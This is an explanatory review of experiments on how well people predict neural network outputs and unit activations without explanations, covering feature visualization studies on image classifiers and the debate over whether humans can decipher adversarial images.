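# How well people predict neural networks without an explanation

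## Predicting a model without being told how it works

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules, or at least a usable account of them. One common test of such an account is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. But people can predict a good deal without one. The *no-explanation baseline* is the accuracy they reach when they see an input but no explanation of the network, and an explanation method deserves credit only for the accuracy it adds to this baseline.

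Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained a network to label short excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and asked students to predict its labels. Someone who knows only the network's task can judge each excerpt for themselves and predict the same label, since the network is probably good at its task. This method fails on the excerpt "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which is mostly a complaint but which the network labeled "positive". The network was right on about 81% of test excerpts, however, so the method would succeed about four times in five for anyone who reads the reviews correctly.

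That guess depends on knowing the right answer, but people also have a sense of what usually matters in a text or a picture. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and asked which copy would get the stronger response from one component of a network. The researchers listed some strategies that a participant might use without knowing anything about the network. The participant could pick the copy whose patch is farther from the center, hides less of the main object, covers something uniform such as blue sky, or covers a spot that people rarely look at.

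Knowing how people behave also helps with predicting language models, because these models learn from text that people wrote. To predict how a model will reply to an insult, a user can imagine what a polite person would write back. Chess players have long predicted chess programs in a similar way, by looking for the move that an opponent who wants to win would choose, and this works whether or not the program actually wants to win.

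### The prediction tasks

Most of these experiments are based on tests from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They objected that researchers judged interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed ways to measure it, ranging from trials with doctors doing their real work to simple tasks for lay people. Two of the simple tasks caught on. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *counterfactual simulation*, as first described, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to get a different output.

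Later researchers changed both. Hase and Bansal thought that asking participants to invent edits would not scale, so they edited the inputs themselves and asked participants to predict the model's output for the new version. They changed the excerpt above to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the network still labeled it positive. Counterfactual simulation now usually means this narrower task, in which people see the output for one input and then predict the output for a changed version of it. Forward simulation included an explanation in the 2017 definition, but the term now also covers predictions from the input alone, which experimenters need to tell whether the explanation helped.

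Another problem with the 2017 version is that an explanation of an output can reveal the output. LIME, a popular method that lists the words that pushed a model toward or away from a label, comes with the model's predicted probability for that label, so people can predict the label from that number alone. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained the model's outputs on one set of reviews and tested people on another.

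These tests aim to measure *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when its explanations are available. Hase and Bansal use the word more loosely, calling a model simulatable if a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. In this looser sense, a spelling checker that is nearly always right is highly simulatable for everyone who can spell, although most of them don't know how it works. The stricter definition requires explanations to be available, but a person could still score highly without being helped by them.

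The *chance level* is the accuracy of guessing at random among the possible answers, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. It is very easy to exceed. If a model labels 70 of 100 reviews positive, a person who answers "positive" every time scores 70% without reading any of them.

### Outputs and internal responses

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. It computes these scores through many layers of intermediate calculation, and in some experiments people predict what happens in those layers instead of the output. A *unit* is one component of the network whose level of response to an input researchers can measure. In image networks, it is usually a channel, which is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the picture to produce a grid of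 numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues average the grid into a single number, called the unit's *activation*. One unit may respond to dog faces, another to stripes, and another to a mixture that has no name. Participants didn't need to know these terms, because the instructions described images as "favored" by a machine and the task was to pick the more favored of two.

People can recognize a dog in a photograph without knowing anything about the network, and this helps them guess the network's label, but it doesn't help them guess which of two photographs a particular unit, such as a channel, responds to more strongly. That is a fact about the network only, so they have to guess from what stands out to them in the pictures.

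A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The pick often involves chance, so one prompt can produce several different replies. Experimenters usually reduce each reply to something they can score, such as a yes or no, a choice among four options, or whether the answer is correct. Predicting whether a model will be correct differs from predicting what it will answer, because a person may be sure that a model will fail a question without knowing which wrong answer it will give.

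### What the predictor has already seen

"Without an explanation" can describe people in quite different positions. The conditions that studies tend to mix are these:

1. *No exposure to the model.* People know the task and see the input. Only these predictions are *untutored*.
2. *Examples of its behavior.* People have seen what the model did with other inputs.
3. *Its answer on a related input.* People know what the model answered before someone changed the question.
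4. *An explanation.* People have some account of why the model behaves as it does: a list of influential words, a written rationale, a synthetic image.

Examples and related answers are intermediate. They carry information about this particular model but no account of how it works.

Before making their first predictions in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the students studied 16 reviews with the correct labels and the network's labels side by side, so they had a chance to notice patterns in its labels. Their starting accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a newcomer would do. The design suits the experiment's purpose, because the students later saw the same 16 reviews with explanations attached, and any improvement could only come from the explanations or from luck. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied exposure to examples itself in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People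 Expect?* They collected 19,000 cases, across 79 tasks, in which people who had seen what a language model got right or wrong judged where else it might succeed. The judgments were regular enough for software to predict them.

People who have seen a model's answer to a related question can also assume that it will repeat that answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told 28 volunteers how a "robot" (a language model) had answered a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became the same question about a sports car. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation and 63.4% with it. Many wrote that they expected the same answer again, and the scores without explanations fit that habit. Volunteers were right 82% of the time when the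 edit only swapped one quantifier for another, such as "all" for "some", but 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption behind the question, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Each of those two figures comes from only 100 questions, but the gap is large. Hase and Bansal had guarded against this habit by choosing edits that left the model's output unchanged only half the time.

For individual units, examples can be hard to distinguish from explanations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared participants who saw no reference images, participants who saw photographs that strongly activate the unit, and participants who saw feature visualizations. Feature visualizations are synthetic images that an algorithm builds by adjusting pixels until the unit responds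 as strongly as possible, and they are an explanation method. The photographs are examples of the unit's behavior, and the researchers included them as a baseline, but the paper's title describes them as explaining activations. Both descriptions seem fair. Either way, both groups that saw reference images had been given information about the unit, so neither was untutored.

### Why beating chance proves little

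Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. A person who knows all the answers but nothing about the model can predict 80 of its outputs by writing down the correct answer each time. That score is 30 points above chance, and a good hunch about where the model makes mistakes would raise it. Now suppose a second, equally knowledgeable person is given an explanation of the model and scores 82. The explanation seems very useful if this score is compared with chance, but the second person predicted only two more outputs than the first, a difference that could easily be luck.

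The first person used the *task-solving shortcut*: solve the task oneself and assume that the model gives the same answer. (The name follows Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, who describe it in language models that stand in for human predictors.)

Real people do not know all the answers, but the shortcut survives that. Let the person be right on a fraction $p$ of the questions and the model on a fraction $m$, and assume for simplicity that their mistakes are independent. With two options they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

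$$\text{agreement} = pm + (1-p)(1-m)$$

If a person is right 90% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time, this gives an agreement rate of 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. They will agree more often than that if they get the same hard questions wrong.

The shortcut stops working when $m$ is one half, because the formula then gives an agreement of one half whatever the value of $p$. Hase and Bansal therefore picked their test items so that the network was right on half of them, and checked that participants understood this. On such a test, someone who gives the true label for every movie review scores 50%. In ordinary use that network is right four times in five, so a baseline from balanced items measures how well people spot its errors and probably understates how well they would predict it day to day.

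People do take the shortcut, even when it serves them badly. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked crowd workers to mark the words in a passage that a model would choose as the answer to a question. The researchers had trained one model to follow a silly rule: find the last word of the question and pick the first place where it occurs in the passage. It was right about 15% of the time. Without explanations, workers matched this model's answer on 16% of questions and gave the *correct* answer on 48%. They had every chance to catch on, since they saw the model's actual answer after each question and the analysis dropped everyone's first 15 attempts. (So this "no-explanation" group was not untutored either.)

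González and colleagues connect the result to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People often deny that "no birds can fly" follows from "all birds are animals" and "no animals can fly", but they accept the same argument more readily when it is about cats. Haste may have contributed, because crowd workers earn more per hour when they work fast, and time pressure makes people rely more on their existing beliefs.

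### Intuition as a rival and as a source of hypotheses

If prior belief influences predictions this much, it may also strongly influence whether researchers find an explanation convincing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the whole field relied too much on unverified intuitions, and that this had in some cases produced "illusory progress". One of their two case studies was saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. A map that highlights a cat's ears seems to explain why the model chose the label "cat". But experiments that Leavitt and Morcos review had found that many saliency methods produce almost the same map after all of the model's weights are reset. In many cases a plain edge detector, which involves no model at all, produces a very similar map. The maps look right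 because edges catch the human eye, so a viewer who finds one convincing is relying on their own prior guess.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the complaint to newer methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so the paper recommends comparing each finding with the same method's output on a randomized network. This comparison tests whether an explanation depends on anything the model learned, while the no-explanation baseline tests whether people needed the explanation to predict the model. An accurate explanation of a model that does what everyone expects would pass the first test but not improve people's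 predictions.

In this sense intuition is a baseline for every interpretability method. People can make predictions by intuition alone, and the method's predictions have to be better. Leavitt and Morcos still wanted researchers to use intuition at the start of an inquiry, as a source of falsifiable hypotheses. Their worked example begins with the hunch that neurons specialized for particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions, which is too vague to test. They refine it step by step into the prediction that if the network depends on single neurons that respond to curves, silencing those neurons should lower its accuracy on round objects, with a bigger drop for more specialized neurons.

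People can also test guesses about a model's outputs without an explanation. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them can show it a cow on a beach. If the label changes, they have learned something about the model without using an interpretability method. If the label stays the same, the guess was wrong, and an explanation can improve on unaided guesses only in cases like this.

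## Guessing which images activate a vision network's units

A unit's activation is a number on a scale that has no meaning outside the network, so nobody can tell from a photograph whether it is 4.3 or 1.8. Experimenters therefore ask for a comparison. They run many photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and choose two with very different values. The participant says which photograph has the higher value or, in the plainer wording used for lay people, which one the machine favors.

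Researchers have built such pairs either from two different photographs or from two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden. People who know nothing about the unit score close to chance on the first kind and clearly better on the second.

### Two different photographs

Borowski and colleagues studied Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated it and took their test pictures from the two ends of the ranking. In the first experiment, the correct picture ranked between 91st and 110th from the top, and the wrong one was among the bottom 20.

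Ten people already familiar with this type of network took part in that experiment, in a darkened laboratory. Each judged 45 units under three conditions, with new test pictures each time. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. With nine feature visualizations that strongly activate the unit and nine that have the opposite effect, they were right 82% of the time. With nine natural photographs from each end of the ranking instead, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

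The near-chance result comes from 450 answers, few enough that luck could move the score by about five points in either direction. People could therefore have been slightly better than guessing, but that advantage would be far smaller than the 30 or 40 points that the reference images added.

A second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people on 80 units and found no significant difference between the groups when both had reference images. Borowski and colleagues did not repeat the condition without these images. Nobody has measured how well lay people do in that condition, although it would be odd if lay people could guess what the experts could not.

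The second experiment also varied the number of reference images participants saw. Participants were 73% accurate with a single strongly activating photograph per unit and 64% accurate with a single feature visualization. With nine images from each end of the unit's activation range, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. The steady rise suggests that participants got nearly all their information from the reference images rather than the test pictures.

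Participants looked for shared colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Some worked by elimination, choosing one test picture because the other plainly belonged with the images that the unit responds to least. The easiest units seemed to separate familiar things, such as dogs from humans or food from cats. Some correct answers are hard to explain, and the researchers write that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

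Participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback doesn't help much with a new unit, but it helps when a trial is repeated. When the experimenters repeated six trials from each condition at the end, accuracy rose most in the condition without reference images, and many participants said they remembered the pictures. Their answers on the repeated trials were therefore no longer untutored guesses.

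The advantage of natural photographs also holds outside the laboratory. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the experiment online with 260 crowd workers, leaving out the condition without reference images. The workers were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations.

### One photograph with two hidden patches

A set of photographs that strongly activate a unit may not show which detail the unit responds to. Photographs that contain a dog's eye, for example, usually contain the rest of its face, so the unit could be responding to either. Supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic images isolate the detail that causes the response. If so, people who have seen these images should be able to predict how hiding part of a picture changes the unit's response.

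Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with the occlusion task from the previous section. For each of 18 units in Inception V1, they took the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000, that activated the unit most strongly, and used ten of them. They slid a square patch, 40% as wide as the picture, across every possible position in each photograph. They then made two copies, one with the patch where it reduced the unit's activation the most and one with the patch where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The experiment included 180 of these pairs.

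In total, 323 crowd workers took part. The main results come from the 250 who passed every quality check, 50 in each of five groups, and each worker answered 18 questions. The groups differed in the reference images they saw:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine strongly activating photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images at all

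The group without reference images was right 60% of the time. The other four groups scored between 66% and 68%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Feature visualizations therefore improved accuracy about as much as the other reference images did, and the results don't support the idea that synthetic images are especially good at revealing what causes a unit to activate.

Even the gap of six to eight points may be a little too large. Workers with reference images had to answer all four practice questions in a block correctly, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who needed more than five attempts. The group without reference images was not screened this way, because its practice questions had no obvious answer, so the four groups with reference images may have contained more careful workers.

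However, carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The two first authors, who had designed the task, answered all 180 pairs in all five conditions. They scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, even though they had both expertise and the advantage of seeing the same photographs several times. Workers also took about four to nine seconds per question, and longer when they had reference images to study.

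#### Rules that need no reference images

Zimmermann and colleagues turned the common-sense strategies listed in the previous section into fixed rules and applied them to the same pairs. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area (the one whose pixels vary less). Both rules came within a few percentage points of the people who had reference images, though neither rule uses any information about the unit.

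The object rule's 63% is the average score of three of the researchers, who each judged which copy hid more of the main object. A majority vote of their judgments had an expected score of 70%, higher than any group of crowd workers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because pooling three opinions removes some individual errors, and with only 180 pairs a difference of a few points could be luck. But it does mean that much of the answer was visible in the pictures themselves.

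The vote was also uninformative for 58 pairs, where the judges were so unsure or divided that a simulated coin flip affected the outcome. If the vote was right on about half of those, it must have been right on about four out of five of the rest to reach 70% overall. When a photograph has an obvious main object, guessing that the network responds to that object seems to work very well.

#### Agreement between participants

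People who see the same pictures and know equally little should tend to make the same guesses. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Average values were as high as 0.40 for pairs of participants and for participants paired with the rules. If both parties choose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of trials.

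Two people who are each right 67% of the time would agree on about 56% of trials even if their mistakes were independent, by the formula from the previous section. Agreement on 70% of trials therefore suggests that they also tended to make the same mistakes. Among the rules, participants' choices most closely matched one based on a program that predicts where people look, which chooses the copy whose patch covers the spot that attracts less attention. Their choices least matched the rule of choosing the copy whose patch is farther from the center. Participants appear to have relied on what caught their eye, which often, but not always, coincided with what activated the unit.

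#### Variation between units

Accuracy differed much more between units than between kinds of reference image. Workers did very well on a later-layer unit that apparently responds to a yellow and black pattern. They scored clearly below chance on a unit in an early layer, which usually means that intuition is misleading people.

The five groups, including the one without reference images, had similar scores for most units. Units that were easy with feature visualizations were generally easy without them too. The question was also easier when the two patches affected the activation very differently. An experimenter who tested only easy units would therefore get a high score for any explanation method, and would need the baseline to find out that the units were easy without an explanation.

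### What a pair of pictures gives away

Without reference images, people score near chance on one task and 60% on the other, even though both tasks use the same network, offer the same number of answers and require the same kind of judgment. The scores differ because the image pairs in one task contain more clues to the answer than those in the other.

Take any pair of pictures, A and B, and consider all the units for which the experimenters might have shown this pair. Let $r$ be the share of these units that respond more strongly to A. Someone with no information about the unit has to give the same answer for all of them. If they choose A they are right with probability $r$, and if they choose B they are right with probability $1-r$. The best possible accuracy without any information about the unit is therefore

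$$\text{average over all pairs of } \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

Suppose A is a photograph of a dog and B is one of a plate of food. Some units respond to dogs and others to food, and people can't tell from the photographs which of these units the question is about. Then $r$ is close to one half, and so is the best possible score. But if, for example, the photographs at the bottom of the rankings tended to be plain and empty, people could beat chance by always choosing the busier picture. Borowski and colleagues found near-chance scores, which suggests that any such pattern was weak or that people failed to notice it.

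In the occlusion task, both pictures come from a photograph that activates the unit very strongly. The participant can therefore be almost certain that the photograph contains whatever the unit responds to and that one of the patches hides it. The other patch is placed where it reduces the activation least, which may well be a stretch of sky or grass. The participant can judge which patch hides something that matters instead of working out what the unit responds to. The answer is similar for many units because the whole network learned to recognize objects, and this pushes $r$ away from one half. The object rule uses only the pictures, so its score of 63% is a rough lower limit for the best possible accuracy, and the majority vote suggests that the true figure is higher.

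A later experiment, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), came close to testing this account directly. It used the occlusion task on output-layer units, each of which computes the score for one label, such as "peacock", "hot dog" or "cowboy boot". In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, and participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The researchers found that the less harmful patch often landed on the background. This made the question trivial, because people can guess without an explanation of the network that hiding a peacock lowers the "peacock" score more than hiding some grass does.

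For the main experiment, they removed the easiest clue by moving that patch onto a different object in the photograph or onto another part of the same object. A participant who sees two copies of a photograph, one with a patch over a boot and the other with a patch over a hat, cannot tell which copy has the higher score without knowing whether the unit responds to boots or to hats. The participant could work this out from a feature visualization that looks like a boot.

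So an experimenter can greatly change the baseline by moving one square. If Fel and colleagues had kept the patches from the pilot study and compared their participants' accuracy with chance (50%), even a useless explanation method would have appeared to add 33 percentage points.

### Later experiments with and without the control group

Fel and colleagues wanted to test a method called MACO. Standard feature visualizations tend to fill with fine, noisy patterns when the network is large. MACO prevents this by fixing the balance between coarse and fine detail at the average for natural photographs, so the algorithm can only adjust where the details go. In the main experiment, one group saw standard visualizations, two saw versions of MACO and one saw no visualizations. Everyone answered 57 questions, divided equally among three networks: VGG16 and ResNet50, which are convolutional networks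 like Inception V1, and ViT, which has a newer design called a transformer. The results come from 174 people.

Fel and colleagues analyzed the results as odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Compared with seeing no visualizations, the two MACO versions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 and 2.5. A hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time without help would be right 75% or 79% of the time with it. This is a large effect, and because the study had a control group, it can be attributed to the visualizations.

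The researchers found no significant difference between standard visualizations and no visualizations, and they concluded that the standard method does not help people understand deeper networks. This seems too strong, because their results and those of the 2021 experiment are both consistent with a small benefit. Their estimates imply that standard visualizations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. The 2021 improvement from 60% to 67%, which was significant, multiplied the odds by a little over 1.3.

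Fel and colleagues also found ViT the hardest of the three networks "to interpret". The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16 than for ViT. But the statistical model behind this comparison assumes that the difference between networks is the same whether or not people see visualizations, and a version without this assumption fit the data almost equally well. So ViT's low scores may have little to do with explanations, and people may just find it harder to guess, unaided, which parts of a picture matter to ViT.

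The researchers excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. Some of them had probably misunderstood the question, but someone guessing at random will occasionally score that badly too. Excluding unlucky guessers but not lucky ones slightly raises the average in every group, including the baseline.

#### Comparisons with chance alone

The largest study of this kind, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), had no group without reference images. It returned to pairs of different photographs and tested 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. With natural photographs as references, workers were right about 80% of the time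 for every network. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network where the researchers tested them. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

The researchers call the share of correct answers an "interpretability score" and compare it with 50%. That is a reasonable substitute for the missing baseline, since people without reference images had previously scored near chance, but that earlier result came from ten experts and one network. Comparing networks also requires the baseline to be equally low for all nine, which no one checked. The networks differ by only a few points, so even a small difference in baselines could change their ranking. A small difference could hardly overturn the main conclusion, though, because it would take a large one to hide a large benefit from scale.

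Workers also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when workers saw natural photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw feature visualizations, which are synthetic images.

Experiments with people are expensive. By the estimate of Zimmermann and colleagues, testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each test picture, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones. It then compares the results for the two test pictures and converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. These probabilities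 track human accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. The researchers could then score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. (Others have automated similar tests for written descriptions of the units in language models.)

They checked the program's predictions with 236 crowd workers, who did best on the units it had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest. This experiment used the 2023 set-up and again compared the results with chance. The program can't supply the missing baseline, which is how well people do without an explanation, because its formula uses only similarity to reference images. If the two sets of references are identical, the result is exactly 50%, but a person without useful references can still guess that the dog probably matters more than the lawn. Leaving out such guesses matters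 little for pairs of different photographs, where they are nearly worthless, but it would make the program badly underestimate the baseline in the occlusion task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, scores an explanation by how much it improves people's accuracy compared with having no explanation. The 2023 and 2024 studies could not calculate this score because they measured accuracy only with reference images.

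### Extreme pictures and a small set of networks

All of these accuracies depend on pictures that the experimenters chose to make the task easy. Borowski and colleagues did this to find out how much reference images could help at best. In everyday use, most pictures activate a given unit neither very strongly nor very weakly, and someone who wants to understand the unit needs to predict its response to those as well.

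In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how quickly the accuracy disappears. For two of the networks, they kept the same reference images but took the test pictures from slightly less extreme positions in the ranking. The mildest change used pictures at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural photographs and fell almost to chance with feature visualizations. With natural photographs, it dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

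The test would be unfair if the less extreme pictures activated the unit for a different reason, because the reference images would then be irrelevant. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth hump each time, with no separate cluster of extreme values. This makes a different reason less likely, though a smooth distribution could still result from a mixture of causes. The simpler reading is that people had learned to recognize the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and little else about it.

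People may also predict one unit well and another badly. In the occlusion task, accuracy ranged from below chance to very high among only 18 units. Nor were the units that people predicted best with extreme pictures reliably the ones they still predicted well when the pictures became less extreme. A demonstration with a few well-chosen units is therefore weak evidence about a whole network. Selecting units at random helps, and the 2021 and 2023 experiments both did this for their main questions.

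Reference images can also be misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Robert Geirhos and others that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. A participant may choose the right picture because it shares a color with the synthetic image, while the unit responds to something else that both images contain. The answer counts as correct, but the participant's next prediction based on that color could fail.

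The range of networks is narrow too. The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used only Inception V1, Fel and colleagues used only the output layers of three networks, and the nine networks of 2023 are all image classifiers. Every experiment also rests on the assumption that single units are the right thing to study. A network may instead represent a feature, such as fur, as a pattern of activity across many units, none of which has a clear meaning alone. The 2023 study argues that the above-chance scores are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry, that single units mean nothing at all, because people could not predict such units. That argument works for pairs of different photographs, where the baseline is near 50%. In the occlusion task, people beat chance without knowing anything about the unit, so a score of 60% would not be evidence that the unit has a meaning.

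## Guessing the labels that image classifiers give

A classifier's label, unlike a unit's activation, is an ordinary word, and when the label is correct, people can usually predict it with the task-solving shortcut. Predicting the classifier's mistakes is a better test of whether people know anything about it. The strangest mistakes come from adversarial images, which are made or altered so that a classifier gives them a label people would not expect.

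A 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called some of these images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but the researchers hadn't tested any people. Zhou and Firestone tested 1,800 online participants for *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They told most participants about a machine that identifies what pictures show and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answers.

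### Eight experiments with adversarial images

The first four experiments used 48 "fooling" images. These are patterns that an algorithm evolved until AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier, gave each one a familiar label. AlexNet labeled one golden blob a "bagel", for example. In Experiment 1, participants saw each image with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 98% of participants scored above chance.

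In Experiment 2, the alternative was the label that AlexNet ranked second, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. Experiment 3a offered all 48 labels at once. Experiment 3b did too, but its question was "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

The other four experiments used different kinds of images:

- *Experiment 4:* eight images that look like television static. Participants saw a label, such as "robin", with five real photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched.
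- *Experiment 5:* 100 handwritten digits with some pixels changed, so that a network read a 4 as a 7, for example. Participants chose among the nine wrong digits.
- *Experiment 6:* photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, such as a subway train that a network labeled "milk can".
- *Experiment 7:* computer-generated objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network labeled "power drill".

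Experiments 6 and 7 again offered the network's label and a random alternative from the same set.

In every experiment, more than 80% of participants beat chance. Zhou and Firestone called the first result "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices".

### Beating chance and agreeing with the machine

The share of people who beat chance is easy to mistake for the share of images on which people and the machine agree. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data to separate the two. (A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), had raised the same problem less than three weeks after the original paper came out.)

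In Experiment 3a, a person who guesses at random matches AlexNet on one of the 48 images on average. A participant who matched it on two images therefore counted as beating chance, just like someone who matched it on all 48. The original analysis also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with AlexNet.

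They instead computed the average percentage of images on which a participant chose the network's label:

| Experiment | Choice | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooling images, random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Fooling images, second-ranked alternative | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | The same, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
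| 4 | Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Noise patch, random alternative | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 3D objects, random alternative | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Mean agreement was closest to chance in the digit experiment. The average person matched the network on only 16% of the digits, yet 89% of people beat chance. With enough trials, a very small advantage puts nearly everyone above chance. For example, someone with a 16% chance of matching each of 100 digits will match more than 11 of them about nine times in ten.

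Accuracy also varied widely between images. People did well on a few fooling images, such as the "chainlink fence", that look like what the label describes. But when people had 48 labels to choose from, their most popular answer differed from AlexNet's label for at least three-quarters of the images. On average, AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity.

### How the options and images change the score

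Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from features such as color and curvature. One fooling image that a network labels "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options are a penguin, a baseball and a computer keyboard, but a much harder one if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have a glowing orange curve.

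They tested this with ten of the original images and four options per image, so the chance level was 25%. With random alternatives, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared visible features with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above chance. The network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the similar-looking ones, and had given its label for each image more than 99% confidence.

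This pattern suggests that people eliminate the options that don't fit and guess among the rest. If $k$ options fit the picture equally well and the network's label is one of them, they guess correctly with probability $1/k$. A score of 49.8% is about what someone would get by always narrowing four options down to two. When all four options fit, elimination doesn't help and the score falls to 25%.

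The choice of image matters just as much. The algorithm had produced five images for each label, so Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. They then showed either the best or the worst images to new participants, with random alternative labels. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both sets. Participants agreed with the network about 75% of the time on one "tile roof" image and about 17% of the time on another. So they had recognized some features in one particular picture rather than learned what the network classifies as a tile roof.

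Three further experiments used other kinds of images. With ten options, agreement averaged 26% for images made to fool ImageNet classifiers, but only 13.5% and 10.4% for two kinds of images made to fool a digit classifier. Part of the small excess over the 10% expected by chance came from participants' tendency to answer 0 or 1. The researchers also generated their own static images and asked participants which of three matched a label. Agreement was at chance, and it was not significantly higher for any single image.

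Because people might only be able to predict mistakes that many networks share, the last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when they were similar-looking.

### Firestone's reply

Firestone was one of the reviewers of the critique by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the signed review and their answers alongside it. Firestone compared the 2019 experiments to a test of a diet that someone has called "totally" ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if nobody loses much. Firestone argued that the share of people who scored above chance was likewise a suitable measure for refuting the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable". Nguyen had written to the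 researchers that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2015 paper had only claimed that it is *possible* to produce unrecognizable images, and that this is still true. They accepted that the two measures answer different questions, and they withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound". (An early version of their critique had been blunter: Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, put their conclusion in the title.)

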